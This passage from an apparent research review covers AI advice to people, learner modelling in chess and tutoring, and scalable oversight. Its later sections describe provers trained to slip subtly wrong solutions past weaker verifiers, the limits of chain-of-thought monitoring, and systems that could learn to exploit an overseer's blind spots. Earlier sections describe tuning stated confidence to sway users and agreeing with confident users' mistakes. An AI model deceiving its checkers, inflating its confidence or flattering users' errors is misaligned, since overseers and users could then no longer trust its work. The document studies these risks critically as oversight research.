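| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant, but the decline among non-experts could be due to chance. The researchers think constant advice tires confident people because they keep having to weigh it against their own opinion. If so, a system should give advice less often to people who consider themselves experts.

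However, when one group received no advice, the other was told to switch to an option that was sometimes no better than the one they had chosen. This may have annoyed the self-rated experts and made them less receptive later, so the comparison did not test the effect of silence alone. Following the advice also did not always improve a decision, because each problem had two good answers and the system often recommended the one the person had not chosen. The researchers report some evidence that the experts' decisions became more accurate, but describe it as exploratory.

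### When people change

A model of how someone decides or takes advice may become wrong as they get used to the system. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that they treated people as unchanging, and their participants received no feedback on individual answers. With longer use, people might discover that advice stated with 90% confidence is right only 75% of the time and start to discount it. The system would then have to exaggerate its confidence more to get the same effect.

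One remedy is to keep observing the person. Noti and Chen's policy received a new estimate from the person in every case. As people's first estimates improved relative to the algorithm's, the policy gave less advice without being retrained. Those estimates improved only slightly when measured against what the defendants actually did.

Constant advice can also make people more like the machine. The algorithm never estimated a defendant's risk at zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost never did either. People without advice chose zero in 10.5% of their predictions and were more accurate than usual when they did. The learned policy helped preserve this human strength by giving less advice, and people using it chose zero in 11.0% of their predictions.

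A person's accuracy can also change within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. Most systems that learn to defer assume the expert's accuracy is constant. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), for example, lists changes in expert behaviour as outside its analysis.

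Mou and colleagues model a person's accuracy as changing over time. If a system is 80% sure, it might defer to a radiologist who is 85% accurate early in the day, but not after their accuracy has fallen to 75%. To track such changes, the system uses a network with a memory and tells it whether the person was right the last time the system deferred to them. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, this method was consistently more accurate than standard learning to defer.

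All the experts in these tests were simulated, though some followed the accuracy curves of real people. The system learns how well a person is doing only from the cases it hands over, so if it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it gets no new evidence when the radiologist recovers. In medicine, it may also take weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was right. The tests covered late, wrong and missing feedback, but not with working professionals.

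Another approach avoids modelling how people take advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI decide independently and a second person breaks ties. If each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the expected accuracy is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.826

The terms cover three cases: the person and the AI are both right, only the person is right and the second person agrees with them, or only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. If a single person with an AI adviser keeps 85% of their right answers when the AI disagrees, they would have to accept about 61% of the AI's valid corrections to reach the same accuracy. In the four medical studies in which teams did worse than the AI, doctors accepted at most 41% of such corrections.

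The procedure needs a second person for every disagreement, and it does not solve the problem of unequal partners. If the people are right 60% of the time and the AI 90% of the time, the same formula gives an accuracy of 79%, well below that of the AI alone.

### Is tuned advice still honest?

People normally understand "90% confident" to mean that the system is right in about nine out of ten such cases. If designers choose the number for its effect on users, it no longer means this. A doctor who uses it to decide whether to order another test could be misled, even if the adjustment improves diagnoses on average. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their system can mislead people and that their methods are not yet suitable for practical use.

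They also offer the partial defence that people are bad at interpreting probabilities. If someone treats 70% as little better than a coin toss, a higher number might give them a more accurate impression. This defence works only for people who misread probabilities in the expected way. The experiment applied the same adjustment to everyone, so it misinformed anyone who took the numbers literally. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) examines whether people can notice when an AI's confidence is wrong, which they would have to do before they could correct for it.

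Adjusting an AI's answers to suit a person raises a more serious problem than adjusting only its confidence. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) assume that people lose trust in an AI that contradicts them when they feel sure. In their model, if the AI disagrees with a person in 30% of such cases, the person follows its advice in only 70% of the cases where they feel unsure. They therefore combine two systems, one trained to agree with people when they feel sure and one trained to be right when they feel unsure. On a benchmark built from data on people's accuracy and confidence, the combination improved team accuracy by up to 9% over a standard AI.

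In the model, confident people always keep their own answer, so agreeing with their mistakes does no harm. Real people sometimes change their minds, and a system that endorses a confident mistake loses the chance to correct it and makes the person more certain of something false. A doctor who knew the system did this would have good reason to ignore its agreement.

Noti and Chen offer a more honest design, in which one component estimates the risk and another decides whether to show the estimate. They train the first only for accuracy, so its training does not reward exaggerating to influence the person. But people also draw conclusions when the system gives no advice. In the finance experiment, the researchers told participants that the system gave advice when it judged this useful, although it withheld advice at random. A participant could have taken the lack of advice as a sign that their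 answer was fine. Selective advice is honest only if people are also told the true reason it is sometimes withheld.

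## Does modelling the learner make a machine a better teacher?

Teaching aims to help a person make better decisions later on their own, whereas advice only has to improve the decision at hand. A teacher therefore has to choose which mistakes to work on. Ashton Anderson, who leads the Maia project, complains in the University of Toronto's *New chess AI bridges gap between human and artificial intelligence* that ordinary chess engines list every mistake but "can't separate out what you should work on".

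### Which mistakes are worth correcting?

A model of skill levels can estimate how common a mistake is among players at a given rating, and whether stronger players still make it. Suppose 30% of players rated 1500 make a mistake and 28% of those rated 1900 do too. The mistake is typical, but people evidently reach 1900 without correcting it. If only 8% of players rated 1900 make it, the mistake is typical at 1500 and avoidable, so it makes a better lesson.

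The same comparison helps to choose which good moves to teach. Here is an invented position:

| Move | Chance of winning after it | Played at 1500 | Played at 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 62% | 2% | 3% |
| Sound second choice | 58% | 20% | 55% |
| Tempting mistake | 40% | 70% | 35% |
| Other moves | 35% | 8% | 7% |

The second-best move is the one worth teaching to a player rated 1500. It gains 18 of the 22 percentage points that separate the tempting mistake from the best move, and more than half of players rated 1900 find it. An engine would recommend the best move, but 97% of players rated 1900 miss it, so a player rated 1500 probably lacks much of what it takes to find it.

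Tang and colleagues argue that this kind of teaching needs predictions that are consistent from level to level. If each rating band has a separate network, a coach could mistake a difference between two networks for something that players learn. Even Maia-2 is not fully consistent, so a pattern that recurs in many positions is a safer basis for a lesson than a single position.

Even perfect predictions would leave some doubt about what to teach. Players rated 1900 are different people from those rated 1500, and they may find the second choice because of a broader skill, such as noticing the opponent's threats. Memorising the move would not give a weaker player that skill.

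The Maia team's website, Maia Chess, has an engine that can imitate any Lichess rating from 600 to 2600, and the team recommends it for training, game analysis and coaching. The seven papers on the site test how well models predict moves, recognise players or support a weaker partner, but not whether people improve by using the models. The team also presents its work on skill-compatible agents as a guide to building instructive training bots, although those experiments paired programs with other programs.

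A direct test would randomly divide players into two groups with equal practice time. One group would work on the mistakes an engine rates as worst, and the other on mistakes Maia identifies as typical and avoidable. Researchers would compare the groups on new positions months later.

### Can AlphaZero teach grandmasters?

The best chess players in the world have no stronger people to learn from. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that grandmasters did not already know but could learn.

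When AlphaZero chooses a line of play, its search also examines lines that it rejects. The researchers assumed that some concept, such as gaining space, explains the preference. AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for a list of weights, v, that gives every position on the chosen line at least as high a score as its counterpart on the rejected line:

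v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. If the concept is something AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed. Many lists of weights can meet this condition, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest sum, ignoring minus signs. This leaves most weights at zero and keeps the concept simple.

Many of the resulting concepts were already familiar or applied to only one position. To find the teachable ones, the researchers used an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero as a student. The student initially chose the same move as the finished AlphaZero on less than 20% of the positions that illustrated a concept. The researchers trained it to copy the finished version's policy on some of these positions and tested it on others. They also trained it on random positions to separate learning the concept from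 general improvement. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

They then checked for novelty, keeping a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 out of 1,000 original concepts would pass both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tested the result. Each solved 12 or 16 puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved the same number of new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper reports percentages, and the counts in the table are calculated from those and the number of puzzles.

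| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's position, then retreated it to that square. The grandmaster called the idea clever. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before seeing the solutions, and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

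Altogether, correct answers rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 52. But the study had no control group, and the puzzles varied in difficulty, so the second set may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have just learned to expect unusual moves, which a control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped to rule out. But the scoring may also have missed some learning, because players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. In the later journal version, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept.

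The study also does not show whether choosing lessons with a simulated learner helps. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that teaching a network may be very different from teaching a person. The grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed the filters, so nobody knows whether they would have learned less from the rejected ones.

### Estimating what a learner knows

Tutoring software often keeps a separate estimate for each skill, such as adding fractions, rather than a single rating, and revises these estimates after every answer. This is called knowledge tracing. Albert Corbett and John Anderson published the best-known version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, in 1994. It treats each skill as either learned or not learned, and estimates the probability, p, that the student has learned it.

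A correct answer does not prove that the student has the skill, because students can guess. A wrong answer does not prove the opposite, because they can slip. If g is the chance of guessing correctly without the skill and s is the chance of slipping despite having it, then after a correct answer

updated p = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g)

Suppose p is 0.4, s is 0.1 and g is 0.2. The probability that a student has the skill and answers correctly is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the probability that a student lacks the skill but guesses correctly is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. After a correct answer, p therefore rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. If a student without the skill has a 20% chance of learning it from each exercise, p rises again to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80. After a wrong answer, the same steps would have lowered p from 0.40 to about 0.26.

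The software can keep setting exercises on a skill until p passes a threshold, such as 0.95, and then move on. It can also use Elo's formula to choose how hard the exercises should be, treating each one as an opponent with its own rating. A learner rated 1500 would solve an exercise rated 1300 about 76% of the time and one rated 1500 half the time. Games that adapt to their players use similar estimates to keep a contest even, but a tutor has to find the difficulty that teaches most, which may be different.

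In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (March 2026), Chung, Zhang and colleagues explain why a right-or-wrong record is too crude for a programming course. Beginners rarely write a working program on the first attempt, often because of a typing error, so standard knowledge tracing would show them as never learning anything.

Their system describes each student's progress on a topic with three numbers: how well the student performs at the start, how quickly they improve and how good they could become. It assigns a probability to each of many possible combinations of these numbers. After each problem, a language model estimates how many serious attempts the student made and whether they asked the chatbot for explanations or just for answers. The system then raises the probability of the combinations that fit this evidence.

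The system chooses the next problem by simulating many possible sequences of easier and harder problems. It picks the sequence that should leave the student performing best, sets only the first problem, and then repeats the process using the student's result.

The researchers tested this system in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same lessons and the same chatbot. The system chose problems for a random half of them, and the others worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. In the final exam, which students took without digital devices, those whose problems the system chose scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, with a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.28. That gain would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

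Both groups solved about the same number of problems, but students with the adapted sequence spent more time on them and asked the chatbot better questions. Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

This is good evidence that adapting problems to the learner can help, because everything else about the tutoring was the same. It is weaker evidence for this learner model, because the fixed sequence did not adapt at all and a much simpler model might have produced the same gain. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, notes that the students had volunteered for an optional course and that many were highly motivated. The results cover 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. The researchers excluded the rest for reasons such as dropping out or suspected cheating.

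*Making AI Tutoring Productive* tested a simple way of adapting to the learner in an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee. Some students had to show that they had mastered a type of problem before moving on. This rule alone did not improve their results on a test a week later.

### Practising on simulated students

Testing a tutor on real students can take months, so designers would benefit from realistic simulated ones. Chung's system simulates students in a limited sense. It predicts how much they would improve after each problem, but it does not produce the wrong answers a tutor would have to respond to.

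A language model told to act like a weak student could produce such answers, but it could fail like a weakened chess engine, by making the right number of mistakes of the wrong kind. For example, students who add ½ and ⅓ by adding the tops and the bottoms get ⅖. A simulated student that makes random errors might answer ⅞, and a tutor that practised on it would not learn to recognise the real misunderstanding.

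Researchers could check for this as they did with Maia, by giving real and simulated students the same questions and comparing their wrong answers. They would also need to check how the simulated students learn. Jiao and colleagues noted that a model imitating a novice may still have expert knowledge that it is not using. Such a model could seem to learn from a poor explanation because it already had the right answer.

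*StudentBench* (2026) avoids the problem by using real students. It randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI tutors planned the lessons, wrote the practice problems and taught by text chat. Students learned about as much from the AI tutors as from the human tutors.

### What the classroom trials can show

Most trials of AI tutors compare students who have one with students who do not. They can show whether AI tutoring works in a particular setting, but not how much of the effect comes from modelling the learner. The table compares three such trials from 2026 with the Taipei trial. Effects are in standard deviations of the students' test scores or grades.

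| Trial | Comparison group | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, eight weeks | Ordinary maths lessons | +0.26 |
| Tennessee, two years | Usual remedial maths | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year |
| Large US university | Same course without the tutor | −0.37 |
| Taipei, five months | Same tutor with a fixed sequence of problems | +0.15 |

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial in Sierra Leone, which involved 1,763 students in 48 classes. Half the classes used Gemini, Google's AI model, in about half their maths lessons. Teachers set the goals and wrote the opening questions, students worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Gemini mostly asked guiding questions and rarely gave solutions.

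The researchers don't describe keeping a running estimate of what each student knew, which would have been hard because two students shared each device. The gain should therefore be attributed to the combination of teacher, partner and AI. Its size is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.49.

In Sierra Leone, stronger students gained more, by about 0.2 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation in their starting score. In Taipei, beginners gained the most. This may be because stronger students can direct their own learning, while beginners need a system that chooses suitable problems, but the two trials differed in too many other ways to establish this.

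The Tennessee trial did include a simple learner model, but it was separate from the AI tutor. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied struggling students in 18 middle schools who used the learning platform Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The platform used each student's latest test scores in four areas of maths to choose exercises at their level. Khanmigo gave hints on the current problem, and Oreopoulos and Low list memory of the student as one feature a richer tutor might have.

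The gains were similar to those that earlier research had found for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Almost all students tried Khanmigo, but the typical student sent it a message in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. When Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, students did not use it noticeably more.

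A learner model that relies on conversation has little information to use if students do not talk to the tutor. Chung's system could also use the attempts and corrections that students make while solving a problem. The Tennessee trial cannot show what placing students by test scores contributed, because the same students also got Khanmigo and a new routine. In 14 of the 18 schools, the comparison group also used maths software, some of which adapted to students too.

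The university trial suggests that a tutor can do harm. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity in the online course system by 0.90. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The estimated losses were greater for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

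The tutor may have replaced some of the work that students would otherwise have learned from. Bastani and others found something similar in an earlier experiment, which Oreopoulos and Low cite. High school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in a later exam without it, while students given a version that only offered guidance did not do worse. The university experiment compared having the tutor with not having it, so it cannot show whether any estimates the tutor made about its students helped.

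*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and their students learned more, though activity in the courses did not change. The instructors drew on what they knew about their students, so people did some of the learner modelling. But the trial tested many different tools at once and did not compare them with equally good tools designed without that knowledge.

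## Does a system built for weaker readers make oversight easier?

Unlike good students, who eventually manage without a tutor, people who oversee AI systems may always need help, because they increasingly have to judge work they could not have produced themselves. Developers also train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, so if raters cannot tell a sound answer from one that only looks sound, training rewards both.

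Judging work can be much easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes most people a while, but checking that 89 × 97 works takes under a minute with a pencil. A long program or a scientific argument isn't that easy to check unless its author writes it to be checked. One way to encourage such writing is to train a strong system against a weaker reader.

### Carrying on and checking

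"Legibility" can mean that a weaker agent is able to continue the work, which resembles skill-compatibility in team chess, or that a weaker reader can tell whether the work is right. Work can have one of these properties without the other. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gives the example of reasoning that consists only of the statement that the answer is 5. A weak model can finish the task by copying the 5, but it has nothing to check. A reader may be able to verify every line of a finished proof, even though there is nothing left to continue.

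Oversight mainly needs work that people can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, define this with two conditions:

- Completeness: the strong model produces right solutions, and the checker accepts them.
- Soundness: the checker rejects every wrong solution, including those that a similar model writes in order to deceive it.

Both conditions are necessary, because a checker that accepted everything would never reject a correct solution but would be useless. No real checker meets both conditions perfectly, and the researchers aimed for an approximation.

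### Prover-verifier training

Kirchner's team, at OpenAI, used grade-school maths problems with known answers. The strong model is called the prover and the weak one the verifier. Both came from the GPT-4 family, but the verifier's initial training had used only about a thousandth as much computing power. Training went through several rounds of the same steps:

1. The prover writes many solutions to each problem. A program compares their final answers with the known ones, and the verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones.
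2. The prover practises two roles, depending on its instructions. In the helpful role, it earns reward for right solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data. Both models then start again from their original state for the next round.

Because the verifier trains on the tricks from earlier rounds, the sneaky prover has to find new ones.

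The most effective reward compared each solution's score with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. Any solution at or below the average received −1. Above the average, the reward was the distance from the average, positive if the solution suited the role and negative if it did not. Here is an invented batch with an average score of 0.5:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
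|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but very convincing | 2 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Right and fairly convincing | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Right but hard to follow | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the prover gets the lowest reward for a wrong answer that convinces the verifier. It also loses reward for a correct answer that the verifier cannot follow, which pushes it towards clearer solutions.

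To see whether people benefited, OpenAI researchers asked 75 contractors to judge solutions within 45 seconds each, and collected 15,983 judgements (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs*, 2024). They also tested a prover trained only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. People made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging the original model's.

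Over successive rounds of prover-verifier training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly, even though only the small verifier, not people, had checked solutions during training. By the end, people judged these solutions as well as they had judged the original model's, and the prover solved many more problems than the original model had.

Results were similar when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not get better at resisting tricks. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier cannot check the work at all, and that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier like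 itself. They did not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

This experiment only partly represents the problem of judging work beyond one's own ability. The contractors could presumably have solved most grade-school problems with enough time. The 45-second limit made them weaker checkers, but being rushed is different from not knowing enough to check the work.

### What legibility costs

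Training the prover to be legible improved its accuracy only half as much as training it for right answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the legible prover and 80% for the one trained only for right answers. Researchers call this loss the "legibility tax". Because of it, a developer may prefer the more accurate system, even if nobody can check its work.

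Kirchner's team suspected that the tax was partly avoidable, because their prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested letting one model solve the problem by any method and training another to turn the result into a clear explanation. Kim and Lee tested this with a solver and a "translator". They rewarded the translator for keeping the solver's answer and for convincing a smaller verifier.

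| Model | Accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for right answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Their version of the original method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The comparison with Kirchner's original method is less informative, because Kim and Lee's version of that method did far worse than Kirchner's own. The models were also small and fairly old, and no people judged the translations. Kim and Lee observed that the solutions became shorter and better structured, but this does not show that people could check them better.

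Splitting the work also creates a new difficulty, because a faithful translator has to write up the solver's wrong answers too, and the solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems. During training, the researchers could penalise convincing explanations of wrong answers because they knew the correct answers, but in use nobody would know which explanations to distrust.

### How legible is current reasoning?

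Many language models now write out long reasoning before they answer. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a person could follow this reasoning and whether it contained all the steps the person would need to reach the same answer. They call the second property coverage. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded both properties from 0 to 4, and the researchers converted the grades to percentages. They used difficult questions that the models had answered correctly.

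| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

The grader's scores fell sharply when the researchers encoded the reasoning or replaced words with nonsense, so the grader can detect severe failures. But the grader is a capable AI system estimating what a person could follow, and it may fill in gaps that would stop a real reader. A confused argument can also score well if its sentences are clear, so a high legibility score does not mean that a reader could spot a mistake.

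Roytburg's team got less reassuring results when they gave the reasoning to much weaker readers. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on competition maths, law-school logic puzzles and graduate-level science. They cut the reasoning off at different points and had two small models, with about 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, continue it. A model's transfer score is the average accuracy of these readers over all the cut-off points. If the readers were right 30% of the time after a quarter of the reasoning, 50% after half, 70% after three quarters and 90% after all of it, the score would be 60%.

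GPT-OSS 120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, but ranked eleventh for transfer. In Emmons's test, the same model had a legibility score of 99.7%. These results are compatible because a model with 1 billion parameters may be unable to fill in a step that is obvious to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Legibility therefore depends on the reader.

Accuracy and transfer do not always conflict. Kimi-K2 was among the most accurate models and came first for transfer, though its reasoning was long and repetitive. Across all models, the correlation between accuracy and transfer was only −0.39. Three reward models, which developers use to score answers during training, gave almost no credit for transfer.

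They then tested whether weak models can also check the reasoning they can continue. A small model judged whether pieces of reasoning were right. Some of the wrong ones contained natural mistakes, and others contained errors that a larger model had inserted.

In maths, the higher a model's transfer score, the more often the checker was right when it flagged an error. The correlation was about 0.9 for both inserted and natural errors. Adjusting for the length of the reasoning reduced it to 0.84 for inserted errors and 0.48 for natural ones. In the logic puzzles, the checker raised fewer false alarms about inserted errors when it read high-transfer reasoning, but it did not catch more of them.

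In science, the relationship disappeared after controlling for length. Roytburg and colleagues think this is because checking a scientific claim often requires facts the small model lacks. Showing every step helps a reader who can verify each one, but it doesn't supply missing facts. The researchers tested no human readers, and their results are correlations, so training for transfer might not make errors easier to catch.

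### Can people improve on an AI's judgement?

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested whether people and an AI oversee better together. Both checked 1,918 Gemini-written sentences for factual errors. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgements that agreed. When its confidence was 62% or lower, the researchers replaced its judgement with the majority vote of several people.

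| Who judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The gain came from 280 uncertain sentences, on which the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Since these were only 15% of the sentences, the 11-point advantage raised overall accuracy by less than two points.

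The researchers also compared nine kinds of help on these sentences. Search results and quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's own verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A debate, in which people saw one argument for each verdict, made no significant difference whether the AI was right or wrong.

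Part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may be due to practice, because the people who saw the evidence worked later and some had taken part in earlier rounds. The comparison of the nine kinds of help is more reliable, since different people worked under each condition over the same period. In that comparison, evidence raised individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%.

Practice also changed which help was useful. In a later round, individuals without help had improved to 82.7% accuracy on the full set. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate on the uncertain sentences. Jain and colleagues conclude that help must adapt as people's skill changes.

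*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 1,886 questions about facts, long texts, expert knowledge and deception, with more than 420 people. The AI, GPT-5-mini, was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the people's majority vote was right on 49.9%. Combining the two by confidence gave 69.3%, a gain of about four questions out of 952, which could easily be chance. The people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so even choosing perfectly between the two would have reached only about 78%.

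The researchers also tried two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. One was showing people the AI's two most likely answers, which raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions the AI had answered correctly.

With subtask delegation, the AI split a question into parts and gave the hardest ones to people. This helped with reading and fact-finding but not with detecting deception. For example, given a conversation about gardening, the AI produced subtasks about gardening and left out the question of whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

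### The October 2026 study

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) built on both studies with a larger set of tasks that resemble real oversight. Its 3,957 items came from eight datasets. People had to decide, for example, whether an AI had lied, whether a robot's plan was dangerous or whether an agent was secretly sabotaging its task. The 416 raters gave 35,613 judgements, three per item with no help and three per item with each of two kinds of help. The most common of the three answers counted as the human answer.

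Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the items and the AI, Anthropic's Sonnet, was right on 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of the items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Choosing the right answer whenever either of them had it would therefore have scored 78.0%.

People also complemented an AI better than a second AI did. On the items set aside for testing, always choosing the better of Sonnet's and Gemini's answers would have scored 74.9%, compared with 78% to 79% for people paired with either model. This fits what Steyvers and colleagues found with distorted pictures.

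These figures probably overstate what people could add to oversight in general. The researchers chose tasks on which an AI scored below 70%, because an almost perfect AI leaves little to correct. For example, they dropped a test of finding hidden flaws in programs because the AI scored 95.8%. This choice partly explains why people and the AI performed about equally well.

They tested improved versions of Xu's two kinds of help. In one, raters saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, with a short reason for each but not how confident it was in them. In the other, Gemini split the question into subtasks, explained how each served the overall question and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table shows how the raters' accuracy changed. The last two columns separate the items by whether the same model had answered them correctly on its own.

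| Help | All items | Model wrong | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers from Sonnet | 62.5% to 61.7% | 36.7% to 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 62.5% to 64.5% | 36.2% to 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. With Sonnet's suggestions, the share of items on which only people were right fell from 12.7% to about 7%. As a result, someone who always picked the right answer when either people or the AI had it would have scored about 72% instead of 78%. An overseer who measured only people's average accuracy would miss most of this loss.

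When Sonnet's top answer was wrong, raters seldom picked a right one from elsewhere on the list. On one dataset about lying, only 11% of those who chose from the list did so when it included a right answer. They did not know which answer Sonnet preferred, so they were probably not just deferring to its ranking. The reasons given for the wrong answers may have been more persuasive. With subtasks, people often had little left to do. On the largest dataset, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers.

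The researchers did not establish that they assigned raters to the conditions at random, so some of the difference could come from the raters. On two of the datasets, the assisting AI could not search the web, while the comparison version could. The pattern still agrees with both earlier studies, in which seeing the AI's answers helped mainly when those answers were right.

Choosing between people's answers and the AI's did not improve accuracy on average. Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better partner alone, even when the researchers picked the best selection rule for each combination after seeing the test results. The AI's confidence was only a rough guide to which of its answers were wrong. For a randomly chosen pair of Sonnet's answers, one right and one wrong, its stated confidence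 was higher for the right one only about 73% of the time.

Confidence may be even less informative for some of the most important tasks. In Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Yet Shi and colleagues found that people could correct a relatively large share of the AI's mistakes in this area. An AI that is confidently wrong about whether another system is lying would not pass the case to a person who might notice the mistake.

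### Could a system learn to persuade instead?

A system rewarded for satisfying a model of its overseer can earn that reward by improving its work or by exploiting the overseer's weaknesses. A more accurate model better predicts which errors the overseer will miss. Hamade's chess agents could use their models of weak players in similar ways, and they gained more from setting traps for opponents than from helping partners.

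Prover-verifier training produced some evidence for this worry. The sneaky prover's early mistakes were obvious, but later ones were often a single wrong step in an otherwise sound solution. In a pilot test, ten contractors became worse at spotting the mistakes from round to round. The result is uncertain, because everyone saw the rounds in the same order over a month and may have grown tired.

Kirchner's team also trained a prover only to convince the verifier, whether or not its answer was right. The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds, but the same pilot found no significant improvement in people's judgements. Training a prover to convince a small model therefore does not necessarily help people judge the prover's answers.

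One reply is to reward correctness separately. In the main experiment, the helpful prover lost reward for convincing the verifier of a wrong answer. This works only where the developer knows the right answers. The researchers hope that habits learned on such problems will carry over to others, but they trained and tested on only one kind of problem. Known answers are also scarcest where oversight is most needed, such as when people need a system to explain a complex plan because they can't tell whether it is safe.

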